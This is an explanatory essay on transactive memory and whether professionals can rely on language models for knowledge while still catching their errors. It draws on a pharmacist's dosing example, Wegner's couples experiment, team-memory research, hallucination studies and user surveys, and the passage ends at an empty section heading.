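# Transactive memory and AI: relying on a model for knowledge while still being able to check its work

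## The question and the terms it needs

Transactive memory is remembering who or what holds a piece of knowledge instead of remembering the knowledge itself. Psychologists first studied it in couples, where one partner might remember birthdays and the other tax rules, and each knows what to ask the other. Professionals now use language models in much the same way, asking them for facts, rules and methods that they once remembered, looked up or got from a colleague. A language model is an AI system that has learned from a large body of text and composes an answer to each request. Its answers are sometimes wrong, so someone has to check them. Researchers disagree about whether people who no longer hold the knowledge themselves can still spot the errors.

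Suppose a hospital pharmacist is looking after an elderly patient with weak kidneys who takes twelve drugs. The kidneys clear only some drugs from the blood, so a few of the twelve will build up to harmful levels unless someone lowers the dose. The pharmacist types the twelve names and the latest blood results into a language model and asks which drugs need a change. Within seconds, the model lists four drugs, with a new dose and a reason for each, and doesn't mention the other eight. Three of the new doses are right, but the fourth is twice what it should be, and one of the eight unmentioned drugs also needed a lower dose.

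In everyday use, "knowing" covers several abilities that the pharmacist can have separately. Knowing the fact means being able to say, unaided, that a given drug leaves the body through the kidneys and what dose suits this patient. Knowing where to find the fact means knowing that the dosing handbook has a table for it, or that the kidney specialist will have the answer. A third ability is telling whether an answer is right. A pharmacist who could not have produced the dose may still see that the one on the screen is absurd. Without that ability, the pharmacist may know which handbook to check but not open it, because nothing on the screen looks odd.

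The scene is close to current practice. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, gave four leading models 100 made-up kidney cases, including 75 in which the models had to spot that the patient lacked a kidney-protecting treatment. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, tested a question closer to the pharmacist's. Six investigators asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses in three cases of kidney failure, and compared the replies with doses the team had already agreed on from the literature. Agreement averaged 63 percent, ranging from 28 percent for Google's Gemini to 94 percent for OpenEvidence, whose makers trained it on medical literature. When an investigator asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the highest daily dose could be eleven times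 the lowest.

Those were free models from the summer of 2025, tested on only three cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. In one answer, Claude recommended 320 to 400 milligrams of the antibiotic meropenem a day for a two-year-old weighing 10 kilograms, and stated that this came to 13 to 17 milligrams per kilogram per hour. The correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7, which anyone with a calculator can check. But the daily dose was also wrong. It works out at 32 to 40 milligrams per kilogram, while the literature supports 80 to 120. A reader can't catch this second mistake by checking the arithmetic, and has to know the usual range or be suspicious enough to look it up.

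### Recall, recognition and external stores

Recall is producing an item from memory, while recognition is judging whether an item in front of you is the right one. *Retrieval*, a textbook chapter from UCF Pressbooks, uses exams as an example, with essays requiring recall and multiple-choice tests requiring recognition. People who have studied 100 words will usually do better at circling them on a list mixed with 100 new ones than at writing them all down, because the word itself is nearly the best possible reminder. But people can sometimes recall a word they failed to recognize. They may not pick out "Shaw" on a list as a famous author's surname, yet produce it at once when prompted with "George Bernard".

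A pharmacist recalls the twelve drugs when working from memory, but mostly recognises them when reading the model's list. This change is an old theme in the study of tools. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) draws on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's point that a written list does more than add information, because it turns a problem of recall into one of recognition. That seems helpful for anyone who has to check an answer.

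Recognition can fail because it relies on familiarity. *Memory and False Memory for Information That Is Either Expected or Unexpected* reports an experiment in which the wrong options on a recognition test differed from the true sentences only in minor details. People accepted these wrong options more often when the material fitted their expectations. The researchers suggest that people had kept the gist, or general sense, of the material, which a small change leaves intact. A reader could miss a doubled dose in the same way, because it is a small change to a familiar-looking sentence. The model's answer doesn't mention the fifth drug, so the reader has no sentence about it to recognise.

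Metamemory is knowledge and judgement about what is stored in memory. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time* gives the example of meeting somebody in the street and feeling sure that one knows their name, but being unable to recall it. According to Blake and Castel (2016), in *Metamemory*, people can reliably judge when they will recognise an answer that they cannot recall. Psychologists divide metamemory into monitoring, which means checking what one knows, and control, which means acting on the result. The pharmacist's sense of being unsure about the third drug is monitoring, and opening the handbook is control.

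Such judgements are inferences from whatever cues are available, though, and the cues can mislead. Blake and Castel describe a student who rereads a chapter, finds it familiar and assumes they have learned it. People are also more optimistic about remembering material they get through quickly. In transactive memory, people make the same kind of judgement about other people and sources. The pharmacist needs some idea of what the kidney specialist knows and what the model is likely to get right.

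An external store is anything outside the head that a person expects to get information back from, such as a notebook, a colleague or a model. Relying on one is a form of cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) uses the term for physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone.

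In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) distinguish duplicative offloading, where a person also keeps the information in memory, from substitutive offloading, where the person relies on the external store alone. They compare the first to backing up a file to the cloud while keeping the local copy, and the second to moving the file there. Two pharmacists who send the same question to the same model can look identical to an observer, even if one remembers the dosing rules and is just saving time while the other forgot them years ago or never learned them.

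A model is also an unusual kind of store. The philosopher Andy Clark told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that "it's not quite a person, but it certainly isn't a notebook". According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a search engine points to information, whereas a model turns the information into fluent prose that resembles the user's own reasoning. A model writes a new answer each time, while the number in the handbook's table stays the same.

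### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text to estimate how likely each token, meaning a word or part of a word, is to come next given everything before it. Post-training then adjusts the model towards answers that people rate as helpful. To answer a question, the model draws a token from its estimated probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because each step is a draw, the same question can bring different answers, and Hambrick and colleagues attribute the variation in their doses to this. They also argue that models only match patterns and never calculate, which is harder to maintain for newer systems, many of which write out intermediate steps or run code before they answer.

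The content of an answer can come from three places, which Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Beyond the Parameters*, set out:

- The model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, hold whatever it absorbed from its training text. For the pharmacist that is years of writing about drugs and kidneys, up to the date when training stopped.
- The prompt holds what the user supplied: the twelve names, the blood results, perhaps the hospital's own dosing protocol.
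- Retrieved documents come in while the model is answering. Software splits a collection, such as a drug reference, into short passages, picks those that best match the question and puts them in front of the model, which then writes with them in view.

Each route can fail. Training goes out of date, the pharmacist may forget to give the patient's weight, and the software may fetch a passage about the wrong group of patients. The routes can also conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that models often ignore supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training. A misleading passage could easily shift a model's answer on facts that never change, but models were slower to take up new text on facts that change often. A pharmacist who has just pasted in last month's revised protocol needs the model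 to do the opposite. This resistance was rarer with the kind of documents that real searches return than with artificial test passages. Even researchers find it hard to trace an answer to its origin. They need full access to the model's weights and can still get contradictory results, so a pharmacist reading the finished answer has little chance of telling which route a given dose came by.

A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

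Part of their explanation is statistical. Take a model after its first round of training and use it to sort statements instead of writing them. Half of the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share that ends up in the wrong pile sets a floor under the model's error rate when it writes:

$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sorting}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

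Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Both corrections are usually small. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is 1/364, because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ tends to be small after the first round of training. So a model's error rate when it writes is about twice its error rate when it sorts valid statements from erroneous ones. Birthdays are close to the worst case, because no pattern connects one person's to another's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to invent at least a fifth of them after that first round. Drug doses are presumably easier, since related drugs behave alike and many texts repeat the same figures, but the dose of a rare drug for an unusual patient is closer to the birthday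 case.

The rest of the explanation concerns incentives. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so tuning a model for high scores produces one that guesses. This was visible in the antibiotic trial, where none of ChatGPT's 18 answers acknowledged any uncertainty about its ability to answer. All 18 of Claude's did, but its doses agreed with the literature no more often than those of Microsoft Copilot, which gave such a warning only once. Gemini and Claude supplied some references that did not exist. Perplexity's references were all real, but its doses still scored only 69 percent for agreement with the literature.

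An omission is something relevant that an answer leaves out, like the pharmacist's fifth drug. In one respect it is worse than a hallucination, because the patient can come to harm even when every sentence in the answer is true.

### Two opposed answers

Can the pharmacist rely on the model for the dosing rules and still be the person who checks its work? One answer is that professionals have always worked this way, relying on handbooks they have not memorised and on colleagues whose fields they never studied. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that people have handed their thinking to other people for countless generations. The worry is also ancient, and *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* cites Socrates' fear that writing would make those who learned it forgetful. Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University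 College London, told Pillay that anyone who repeats "such a well-worn argument" should give a good reason why things are different this time. He gave the example of maps, which took away much of people's incentive to memorise routes without reducing their capacity to do it.

The opposite answer is that checking a model requires the knowledge that the user has handed over to it. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that we assume people have the expertise to tell whether the AI is right, while its shortcuts let them skip the effort that builds expertise. *The Memory Paradox* (2025) similarly claims that people who stop memorising the foundations of a subject can weaken the higher skills that depend on them. On this view, a pharmacist who no longer remembers the dosing rules can no longer notice that the fourth dose is double what it should be, or that a fifth drug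 is missing from the list.

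## How groups divide the work of remembering

The social psychologist Daniel Wegner first set out the theory of transactive memory in a 1985 book chapter on couples, written with Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel. They defined transactive memory as "a combination of individual minds and the communication among them" (quoted in Ross, 2011, *A Social Relations Analysis of Transactive Memory in Groups*).

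The members of a transactive memory system hold different knowledge, have some shared sense of who knows what, and pass knowledge to one another. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, complain that researchers often shorten this to "a shared understanding of who knows what", which drops both the differences in knowledge and the communication. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023) contrasts transactive memory systems with team mental models, meaning knowledge about the task and the teamwork that all the members have in common. For example, an operating team shares a mental model when everyone knows the order of the steps, and relies on transactive memory when only the anaesthetist knows the drug doses and the surgeon knows to ask.

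### Item, label and location

Wegner's account divides a stored fact into three parts: the item, which is the fact itself; the label, which is the heading a person would look for it under; and the location, which is where it is stored. When someone remembers a fact, they have the label and the item, and the location is their own head. A person who relies on a colleague has only the label and the location, like a pharmacist who knows that the kidney specialist will know the dose.

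That pharmacist has nothing to compare the specialist's answer with, so how much they trust it depends on what they believe about the specialist. A person who lacks even the label won't ask, because they don't know there is anything to find out.

Psychologists describe an individual's memory in three stages: encoding (taking information in), storage, and retrieval. Wegner applied the same stages to groups. Members encode a fact together when they talk about it and settle who will keep it and in what form. They store it in their individual memories. They retrieve it when one member asks another, or asks around to find out who would know.

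For this to work, each member needs what Wegner called a directory, a record of which source knows what, and how well. He took the idea from computing. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) explain in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* that computers with separate memories can share them if each keeps a short, up-to-date record of what the others contain. Wegner (1995) named three processes that such a network needs in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*. Directory updating is learning who knows what, information allocation is giving new facts to the members who should hold them, and retrieval coordination is using the directory to plan a search.

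When a pharmacist joins a hospital, her colleagues can at first only guess what she knows from things like her age and job title. Wegner and colleagues call such guesses defaults, and point out that people make them even about strangers, largely from stereotypes. Her colleagues improve their directories, or their sense of who knows what, when she agrees to look after kidney dosing, when they hear her correct a doctor about it, and when they notice that she gets news from the kidney ward before they do. According to Wegner and colleagues, people credit knowledge to whoever had access to it first, longest or most recently, much as scientists do when they choose whom to cite.

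The duty pharmacist reads the notice and forwards it to the specialist instead of learning the new figure, a step called allocation. She now has the item, and he keeps a label, something like "new kidney dose for that antibiotic", and a location, which is her. On Friday night a doctor rings to ask about the dose. The duty pharmacist remembers that the specialist has the number, but not the number itself, so he phones her. Huebner's *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* describes retrieval in Wegner's theory as a quick check on whether a memory is inside or outside one's own head, followed by a spoken question if it is outside. If her answer is wrong, her colleagues have a reason to change their directories.

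Every step can fail. The duty pharmacist may assume that the specialist has seen the notice, while the specialist assumes that the duty pharmacist has dealt with it, so nobody learns the new dose. Wegner and colleagues describe the same lapse in couples, when each partner leaves something for the other to remember. If the specialist takes a job elsewhere, her colleagues still know the label and location of the information but can no longer ask her for it. Huebner compares the resulting feeling to the "404" error that a browser displays when a web page is gone.

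### The couples experiment

In 1991 Wegner and colleagues tested whether couples have such an arrangement. They recruited 59 couples at Trinity University in San Antonio, Texas, who had been dating exclusively for at least three months and had been close for about 20 months on average. They randomly chose which couples to keep together and which participants to pair with a stranger of the opposite sex.

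Each pair then studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined word or phrase, such as "Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur". The sentences came from seven categories: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. Each card held four sentences, and the pair turned over a new card every 30 seconds for eight minutes. The experimenters told partners to remember the items as a pair for a joint test, but did not let them talk. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners separated and each wrote down every item they could remember.

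The experimenters also explicitly assigned some of the pairs a split, with one partner as the expert in certain categories and the other as the expert in the rest. Labels on the table reminded them who had which. Each split was copied from an earlier participant's answers, so it could match a couple's own habits only by chance.

Couples had directories, and the two partners' directories mostly matched. When the experimenters asked who knew more about each of the seven subjects, partners agreed on an average of 5.52. Strangers, who compared themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.04. Guessing at random would produce agreement on 3.5.

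The table below gives the memory scores. The last column can be calculated from the other two, since adding the partners' lists together counts shared items twice.

| Pair | Items recalled by at least one partner | Items recalled per person | Items recalled by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples, no plan | 31.40 | 18.90 | 6.4 |
| Strangers, no plan | 27.64 | 16.31 | 5.0 |
| Couples with a plan | 23.75 | 13.66 | 3.6 |
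| Strangers with a plan | 30.14 | 18.21 | 6.3 |

Without a plan, couples recalled nearly four more items than strangers. The evidence for this advantage is weak. Wegner and colleagues had predicted its direction and so used a one-tailed test, in which the difference was significant at the 5 percent level. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would have missed that level. They themselves call the result "not particularly robust". The harm that the plan did to couples is much clearer. It cost them almost eight items, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such experiments. Strangers with a plan did slightly better than strangers without one, but by too little to rule out chance. (The paper also prints the strangers' averages as 25.43 and 30.78, which do not fit its other figures.)

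Wegner and colleagues had expected the plan to hurt couples by interfering with the tacit arrangement they already had. A couple would follow the plan for some items and their old arrangement for others, so neither partner would take charge of some items. The results only partly fit this explanation. Couples did reliably worse than strangers on just one kind of item, those that lay in a person's usual area and that the plan also gave to that person. They recalled 17 percent of these, against 28 percent for strangers. So a woman who knew more about psychology than her boyfriend tended to forget the psychology items once the experimenters had told her that psychology was her job.

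Wegner and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have made people unsure of the arrangement or overconfident about it, or may have disrupted something that works best without attention, like a tennis stroke that falters when the player starts to analyse it. They can rule out a general loss of effort, because the couples did as well as everyone else on the jigsaw. But only 21 pairs provided complete data for the analysis by item, the overall pattern was not statistically significant, and nobody had predicted it. The experiment is good evidence that an outside plan can disrupt a couple's memory, but it provides little evidence of how this happens.

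It also covers only part of the theory. The partners studied in silence and wrote their lists alone, so they could not coordinate retrieval by asking each other questions. The scores reflect only how people took in information when they expected a partner to share the work of remembering.

### Learning a task together

Groups at work use what they remember to do a job, and their members usually talk to each other. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught people to assemble transistor radios, training some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in same-sex groups of three. Those who had trained together stayed in their groups, while those who had trained alone were grouped with new partners. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better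 radios.

To find out why, Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups at work. Raters looked for members who specialised in remembering different parts of the job, worked together smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge of radios. The researchers concluded that training together helped mainly because it produced a transactive memory system.

A good part of the benefit of training together seems to come from knowing who is good at what, though people who train together also get to know each other and may make a happier team. Richard Moreland and others ran further radio experiments to separate these explanations. In one, they gave groups whose members had trained apart a team-building exercise, and these groups still did worse than groups that had trained together. In another, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained members apart but told them how each person in the group ranked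 on the relevant skills. That information improved performance, although the members had never worked together.

### Signs of a working system

Researchers can't film every team or test what each member knows, so most of them look for outward signs. Kyle Lewis turned the three things that the radio raters had looked for into a questionnaire in 2003:

- Specialization means that members hold different knowledge.
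- Credibility means that members rely on one another's knowledge.
- Coordination means that they combine the knowledge smoothly, with little confusion.

The questionnaire, which UC San Diego includes in a list of key measures, has 15 statements that team members rate on a five-point scale.

Lewis and Herndon warn that many researchers mistake specialization, credibility and coordination for parts of a transactive memory system, when they are signs of one. One sign alone proves little, since a team may coordinate well because of a strict hierarchy or a detailed schedule. Only the three signs together give grounds for thinking that members are drawing on one another's memories.

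The questionnaire has a more serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether the answers are right. Credibility measures how much members rely on each other, so a team could rate it highly while relying on the wrong person. In *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, Brandon and Hollingshead (2004) proposed three qualities that address this problem more directly. Accuracy is the degree to which members are right about each other's expertise, sharedness is the degree to which they have the same picture of the system, and validation is the degree to which they take part in it. Brandon and Hollingshead call the best case, in which all three are high, convergence.

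The pharmacy could have one of these qualities without the others. If everyone agrees that the specialist is the person to ask about kidneys, sharedness is high, but their agreement is inaccurate if she stopped reading new notices two years ago. Validation is low if she never accepted the role and reads only the notices that interest her, and her colleagues may not find out until they need an answer.

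Real groups may agree less than the theory suggests. Ross asked members of engineering project groups who among them was an expert and whom they went to for knowledge, using two samples of student groups (55 and 77 groups) and seven groups from a company. She separated three influences on the answers: the rater, the person rated, and their particular relationship. If a group shares one directory, most of the variation should come from the person rated, because everybody would name the same experts. Groups that had spent more time together showed some agreement of this kind. But seeking knowledge depended mostly on the person asking, since some people asked everyone and others asked no one. Members of the better-performing groups were likely to exchange knowledge through particular relationships. A useful directory may therefore be quite personal, listing the people its owner can ask even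 when the rest of the team would ask someone else.

Lewis and Herndon report that laboratory and field studies have consistently found that teams with stronger transactive memory systems tend to perform better. Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues, in *Transactive memory systems in context*, pooled 76 studies to examine how a team's circumstances affect both the growth of such systems and the team's performance. The size of the link depends a good deal on circumstances. In Lewis and Herndon's review, it is quite strong for production and assembly tasks, such as building radios, and relatively weak for some others. They argue that a transactive memory system should help most when members share a goal, can split the job into parts and can demonstrate that an answer is correct.

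Correlations in working teams also don't establish the direction of causation, because people whose team is doing well have good reason to say that they trust their colleagues. The radio experiments are stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided who trained together. Some teams also coordinate well without the usual signs. Lewis and Herndon cite emergency response groups whose members come and go and may have conflicting goals.

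### Whose memory is it?

Wegner presented his theory as a modern version of the "group mind", an idea that had dominated early social theory and then fallen out of favour. Critics have doubted ever since that a group remembers anything beyond what its members remember. Barnier, Klein and Harris (2018), who are sympathetic to Wegner, name two core difficulties in *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*: moving between the individual and group levels, and measuring whether anything new emerges at the group level.

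The couples experiment illustrates both. Partners wrote separate lists of the items they remembered, and a pair's score was the number of different items on the two lists. The lists had an average of 5.28 items in common, close to the four or five expected by chance if two people each remember 17 of 64 items at random, so the small overlap doesn't show that partners divided the work. Couples without a plan had slightly more items in common than strangers without one, and did better because each partner remembered more. Wegner and colleagues similarly wrote that the plan mainly affected individuals. Huebner's account of the experiment places the interference at the level of the group, which goes further than the data support.

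Huebner describes how an individualist could take the objection further. People constantly leave information in their surroundings and retrieve it when needed. For example, they look in the refrigerator instead of memorising what is on each shelf, and nobody thinks the refrigerator is remembering. On this view, a husband who asks his wife what date something falls on is using her as he would use a calendar, and all the remembering happens in his head or hers.

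Huebner replies that a cognitive system exists wherever a network of mechanisms is integrated closely enough to solve a cognitive task together, whether or not it fits inside one skull. Researchers have to discover case by case how far that network extends. Computers in different rooms can work as a single memory if each has a directory of the others, so in principle people can too. But he concedes that Wegner gave only a rough account of how the parts fit together, and he ends up defending a narrow claim. His best cases are people who rebuild a memory of a shared experience in conversation. Michaelian and Arango-Muñoz, in *Collaborative Memory Knowledge*, argue that remembering together also challenges the traditional view that knowledge from memory is a justified belief in one person's mind.

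Experiments that change a group's membership offer a better reply to the measurement problem. In a 2007 study by Lewis and others, which Lewis and Herndon summarise, groups learned an assembly task, and some then had a member replaced. Those groups tended to keep using their old arrangement, and their performance suffered. The researchers traced the poor results to errors in how members divided up, passed on and retrieved knowledge, not to gaps in what the group knew. Adding up what the individuals knew would not have predicted the failure. This doesn't require a group mind, but studying individual memories alone can miss how a group uses what its members know.

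This dispute matters less than one might expect to a person who has to act on a colleague's answer. Whether the memory belongs to the pair or to the colleague, the person asking knows the item's label and location but not the item itself.

### Safeguards in human groups

Overlapping knowledge helps people who rely on each other avoid passing on mistakes. If two members know the same fact, either can notice when the other gets it wrong, and Huebner observes that groups often store some kinds of information more than once. Lewis and Herndon add that members with different knowledge can support or undermine a proposed answer on several grounds. For example, a kidney doctor who has never learned the pharmacy's dosing table may still know that a patient on that dose last month became ill.

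But specialisation also reduces the overlap in what members know. Lewis and Herndon describe how, over time, mutual reliance lets each member learn more about their own area while the group's knowledge becomes more divided. This makes the group efficient but leaves fewer people who could spot a specialist's error. In the couples experiment, fewer than one in five of the items a pair recalled were on both partners' lists. For the rest, a partner who heard a wrong answer would have had no memory of their own to check it against.

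Feedback can partly make up for this, because a person can see that something has failed without knowing the right answer. If a radio stays silent, its builders know that someone was wrong about the wiring. Lewis and Herndon argue that tasks with a demonstrably correct answer make it obvious who knows their subject, so members' directories become more accurate as they work. This correction is weaker when the right answer is a matter of opinion, and it can also be weak when a right answer exists but nobody learns it. For example, a patient may recover despite the wrong dose, leaving the specialist's reputation intact.

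Groups also have to act when they learn that something has changed. In the 2007 study, groups that had swapped a member did badly when left alone. When the researchers coached similar groups to stop and reflect on what their members knew, the problem disappeared, and these groups did better than groups whose membership had never changed.

Colleagues are also accountable to one another. Ross stresses that members must take responsibility for the information in their own areas, and Wegner and colleagues describe couples who divide responsibilities openly, so that whoever agrees to do the bills becomes the source for everything financial. Someone who has accepted a subject has a reason to keep up with it, and her colleagues know whom to go back to when an answer proves wrong. But assigning responsibility doesn't guarantee knowledge. In the couples experiment, assigning subjects didn't reliably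 help even strangers, although Wegner and colleagues suspect that such assignments need more practice than eight minutes allows. The arrangement also depends on goodwill. Lewis and Herndon cite research by Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak, who argued that experts whose goals conflict may keep useful knowledge to themselves.

The last protection is that a colleague with good metamemory can say they don't know or pass the question on. In the couples experiment, participants wrote down between 14 and 19 correct items on average, depending on the condition, and only 1.45 wrong ones. When they couldn't remember an item, they usually left it blank, though the instructions that Wegner and colleagues report set no penalty for a wrong item. Someone under pressure from a doctor on the telephone may be more tempted to guess than someone recalling a list of words. But when the kidney specialist replies, "I don't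 know that one, try the children's ward", the duty pharmacist avoids a bad dose. He can also note in his directory that her knowledge doesn't cover children, and who to ring next.

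## Whether a language model can be a partner in transactive memory

A pharmacist who asks a language model for a dose is much like one who calls a kidney specialist. Both know what information they need and where to find it, but don't hold it themselves, and this is enough to make the model an external store. A partner in Wegner's sense does more. The specialist also keeps track of what her colleagues know, sends them news in their areas, and has agreed to look after kidney dosing. Language models have very wide knowledge, and some products now keep notes about their users. But no model has taken on responsibility for a subject, and users have trouble learning which of a model's answers deserve trust.

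### Stores and composers

If the pharmacist correctly copies a dose from the handbook into a notebook, the entry won't change, so one check covers every later use. Because a language model composes each answer afresh, checking its answer on Monday doesn't show whether its answer to the same question on Tuesday is right. In Wegner's terms, the model is a location that doesn't contain a fixed item, so the pharmacist's directory can record only how often the model answers that sort of question correctly.

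Many systems combine a store with a composer. When software fetches the hospital's dosing protocol and gives it to the model, the protocol is the store and the model composes an answer from it. If the pharmacist can see the retrieved passage, checking is easier, because someone can verify the protocol once and the pharmacist then only has to compare the answer with it.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for work that a person and a generative system produce together. They place it between intended creation, which the person directs from within, and extended cognition, in which outside resources perform part of the process. The user's wording partly determines the system's answer. A pharmacist who asks which drugs need a lower dose may get a list of lower doses with no mention of the drug that the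 patient should stop taking. A notebook doesn't have this problem, because its entries stay the same however its owner phrases the question.

### Using a source while doubting it

Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, 2026) interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI, 11 of them daily or almost daily. They based their questions on Lewis's specialization, credibility and coordination. Participants had a good idea of what they wanted to use the models for, mainly editing text, programming and finding things out, and they often asked a model before asking a person. So they had directory entries for the models, much as they would for a colleague.

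Participants also doubted the AI. One complained that it "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". Under transactive memory theory, people would be expected to stop asking a source they consider unreliable, but these participants kept asking and checked the answers. Meske and colleagues propose that a directory entry can carry a "trust marker", a reminder to verify answers from that source.

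Participants were happy to let a model polish text whose content they had already vetted, but were suspicious when it supplied facts they didn't know. That is sensible, but it means users have the most to check where they know the least. They often didn't check what human colleagues told them. One participant said that if her supervisor says something "then it must be that way", because he is much smarter than she is. She would presumably be more likely to miss a mistake by her supervisor than the same mistake by a model.

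The interviews averaged 29 minutes, and they record what people say they do. Nobody tested whether the participants' checks caught any errors.

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, surveyed 645 students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. The students rated statements about their own thinking and memory, their familiarity with generative AI, and their partnership with it. When people rate human teams, specialization and coordination are separate signs of a transactive memory system. In this survey, the statements about these two merged into a single scale, which suggests that a questionnaire for human teams may not measure quite the same things when the partner is a model.

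Akgun and Toker argued that people must see a model as a credible partner before they will actively evaluate its output. Their data don't support this, since credibility had almost no correlation with critical thinking (0.03). Students who said they divided and coordinated work with the tool, or reworked its suggestions, were a little more likely to report critical thinking (correlations of 0.17 and 0.14, respectively). Familiarity with the tool seemed to matter only because familiar users did more of these two things.

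The researchers measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question about whether students had "ever engaged in reflective or critical thinking" on the academic task with the tool. Students who said yes then picked the tactics they had used, such as comparing the output with other sources, and the researchers removed 26 respondents who gave no evidence of any. This helps against empty claims, but a student who once looked up a reference gets the same score as one who verifies every sentence. The question also gives "assessing the quality and reliability" of outputs as an example, which is similar to the statements about reworking suggestions, so some of that correlation comes from asking similar things twice.

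Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the answers. Akgun and Toker also chose which factors to keep by looking at their correlations with the outcome in the same sample, which tends to make a statistical model look better than it is. The survey took place at a single point in time, so careful thinkers may just organise their work with AI more carefully. Overall, the survey provides slight evidence that how people work with a model matters more than how much they trust it, but no evidence on whether they can spot a wrong answer.

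### The model's record of the user

In a human team, each member has a directory of what the others know. The duty pharmacist knows what the specialist knows, and the specialist knows roughly what he knows, so she can skip the basics and mention the one thing he is likely to miss. The participants in the interviews found nothing like this with AI. One didn't believe that it would ever give him less background on a topic he already knew well. The AI could use what participants had told it within a single chat, but in a new chat "it's always like a restart". Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI has no lasting metamemory about its users, only a temporary memory limited to the conversation.

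That conclusion is out of date for the main products. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 extended it to let answers draw on all of a user's past chats. In February 2025, Google enabled Gemini to refer to earlier chats. Anthropic added memory to Claude for business customers in September 2025 and for paying individuals a month later. Meske and colleagues don't say when they held their interviews, so the participants may have used older versions or left the feature off.

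Memory features save short notes about the user, or search old conversations, and add the relevant text to the prompt before the model answers. They don't retrain the model, so the memory is ordinary stored text, separate from the model that composes the answer. A saved note such as "hospital pharmacist, works with kidney patients" carries over from one chat to the next, and is roughly equivalent to an entry in a colleague's mental directory of who knows what.

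But this entry is based on little evidence. It comes from what the user has typed, so it resembles the guesses that new colleagues make from a job title. Colleagues soon improve those guesses by watching the pharmacist work, but a chat product usually has only the user's own account. A wrong note could do harm, since a model that treats the user as a kidney expert might leave out a warning the user needed. However, users can generally read their saved notes and delete the wrong ones, which they can't do with a colleague's opinion of them.

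The notes also tend to describe one person, but a pharmacy needs to know who knows what across the whole department. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* proposes that AI systems could map expertise across a team, including teams whose members rarely meet. However, *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a digital dashboard tracked what each team member knew. The dashboard made performance worse in teams small enough for members to keep track themselves.

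A good partner also knows the limits of their own knowledge. Saved notes about the user don't give a model this ability, and models still often guess when they should answer "I don't know."

### Who starts, and who is responsible

The interviewed participants always started the exchanges with the AI, whereas human colleagues came to them with questions and news of their own. Participants called the relationship "boss-employee" or described the AI as an assistant or service provider. They pasted in code, notes and whole documents, and got revised versions back. One psychologist took notes in bullet points during diagnostic conversations, pasted them into ChatGPT, copied the resulting text into her reports and corrected it there.

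Wegner's theory calls this last part allocation, and products have started to offer something like it. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, a feature that does research overnight, guided by a user's past chats, and presents the results in the morning. A pharmacist might learn about a changed dose this way without asking. But they can't count on Pulse as they could on a colleague who has agreed to read the notices, because nobody has accepted the job of catching the change.

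Gupta and colleagues set out a research programme for mixed groups of people and machines, called COHUMAIN (collective human-machine intelligence). It centres on four problems: members must work out one another's goals, work out one another's knowledge and skills, align their goals, and coordinate what they know as circumstances change. AI might help by assisting one person, coaching the group or monitoring how the group behaves. Gupta and colleagues don't show that any of this works. The studies of mixed teams they review mostly found that all-human teams did better, largely because people shared information more efficiently, though those studies predate current language models.

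It is harder to make a model responsible for a subject than to give it memory or initiative. Gupta and colleagues point out that an AI agent's goals come partly from its designers, who are outside the group and may want other things, such as profit. They also warn that people may rely on an AI teammate so heavily that neither their own memory nor the group's develops properly. If the kidney specialist stops reading notices, her manager can ask her to resume or give the job to somebody else. The hospital can complain to the developer or stop using the model when its knowledge of a drug goes out of date, but until someone spots the problem, nobody is keeping up with that drug. The practical remedy is to make a named person responsible for the doses, whether a person or a model drafts them.

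### Machines in working teams

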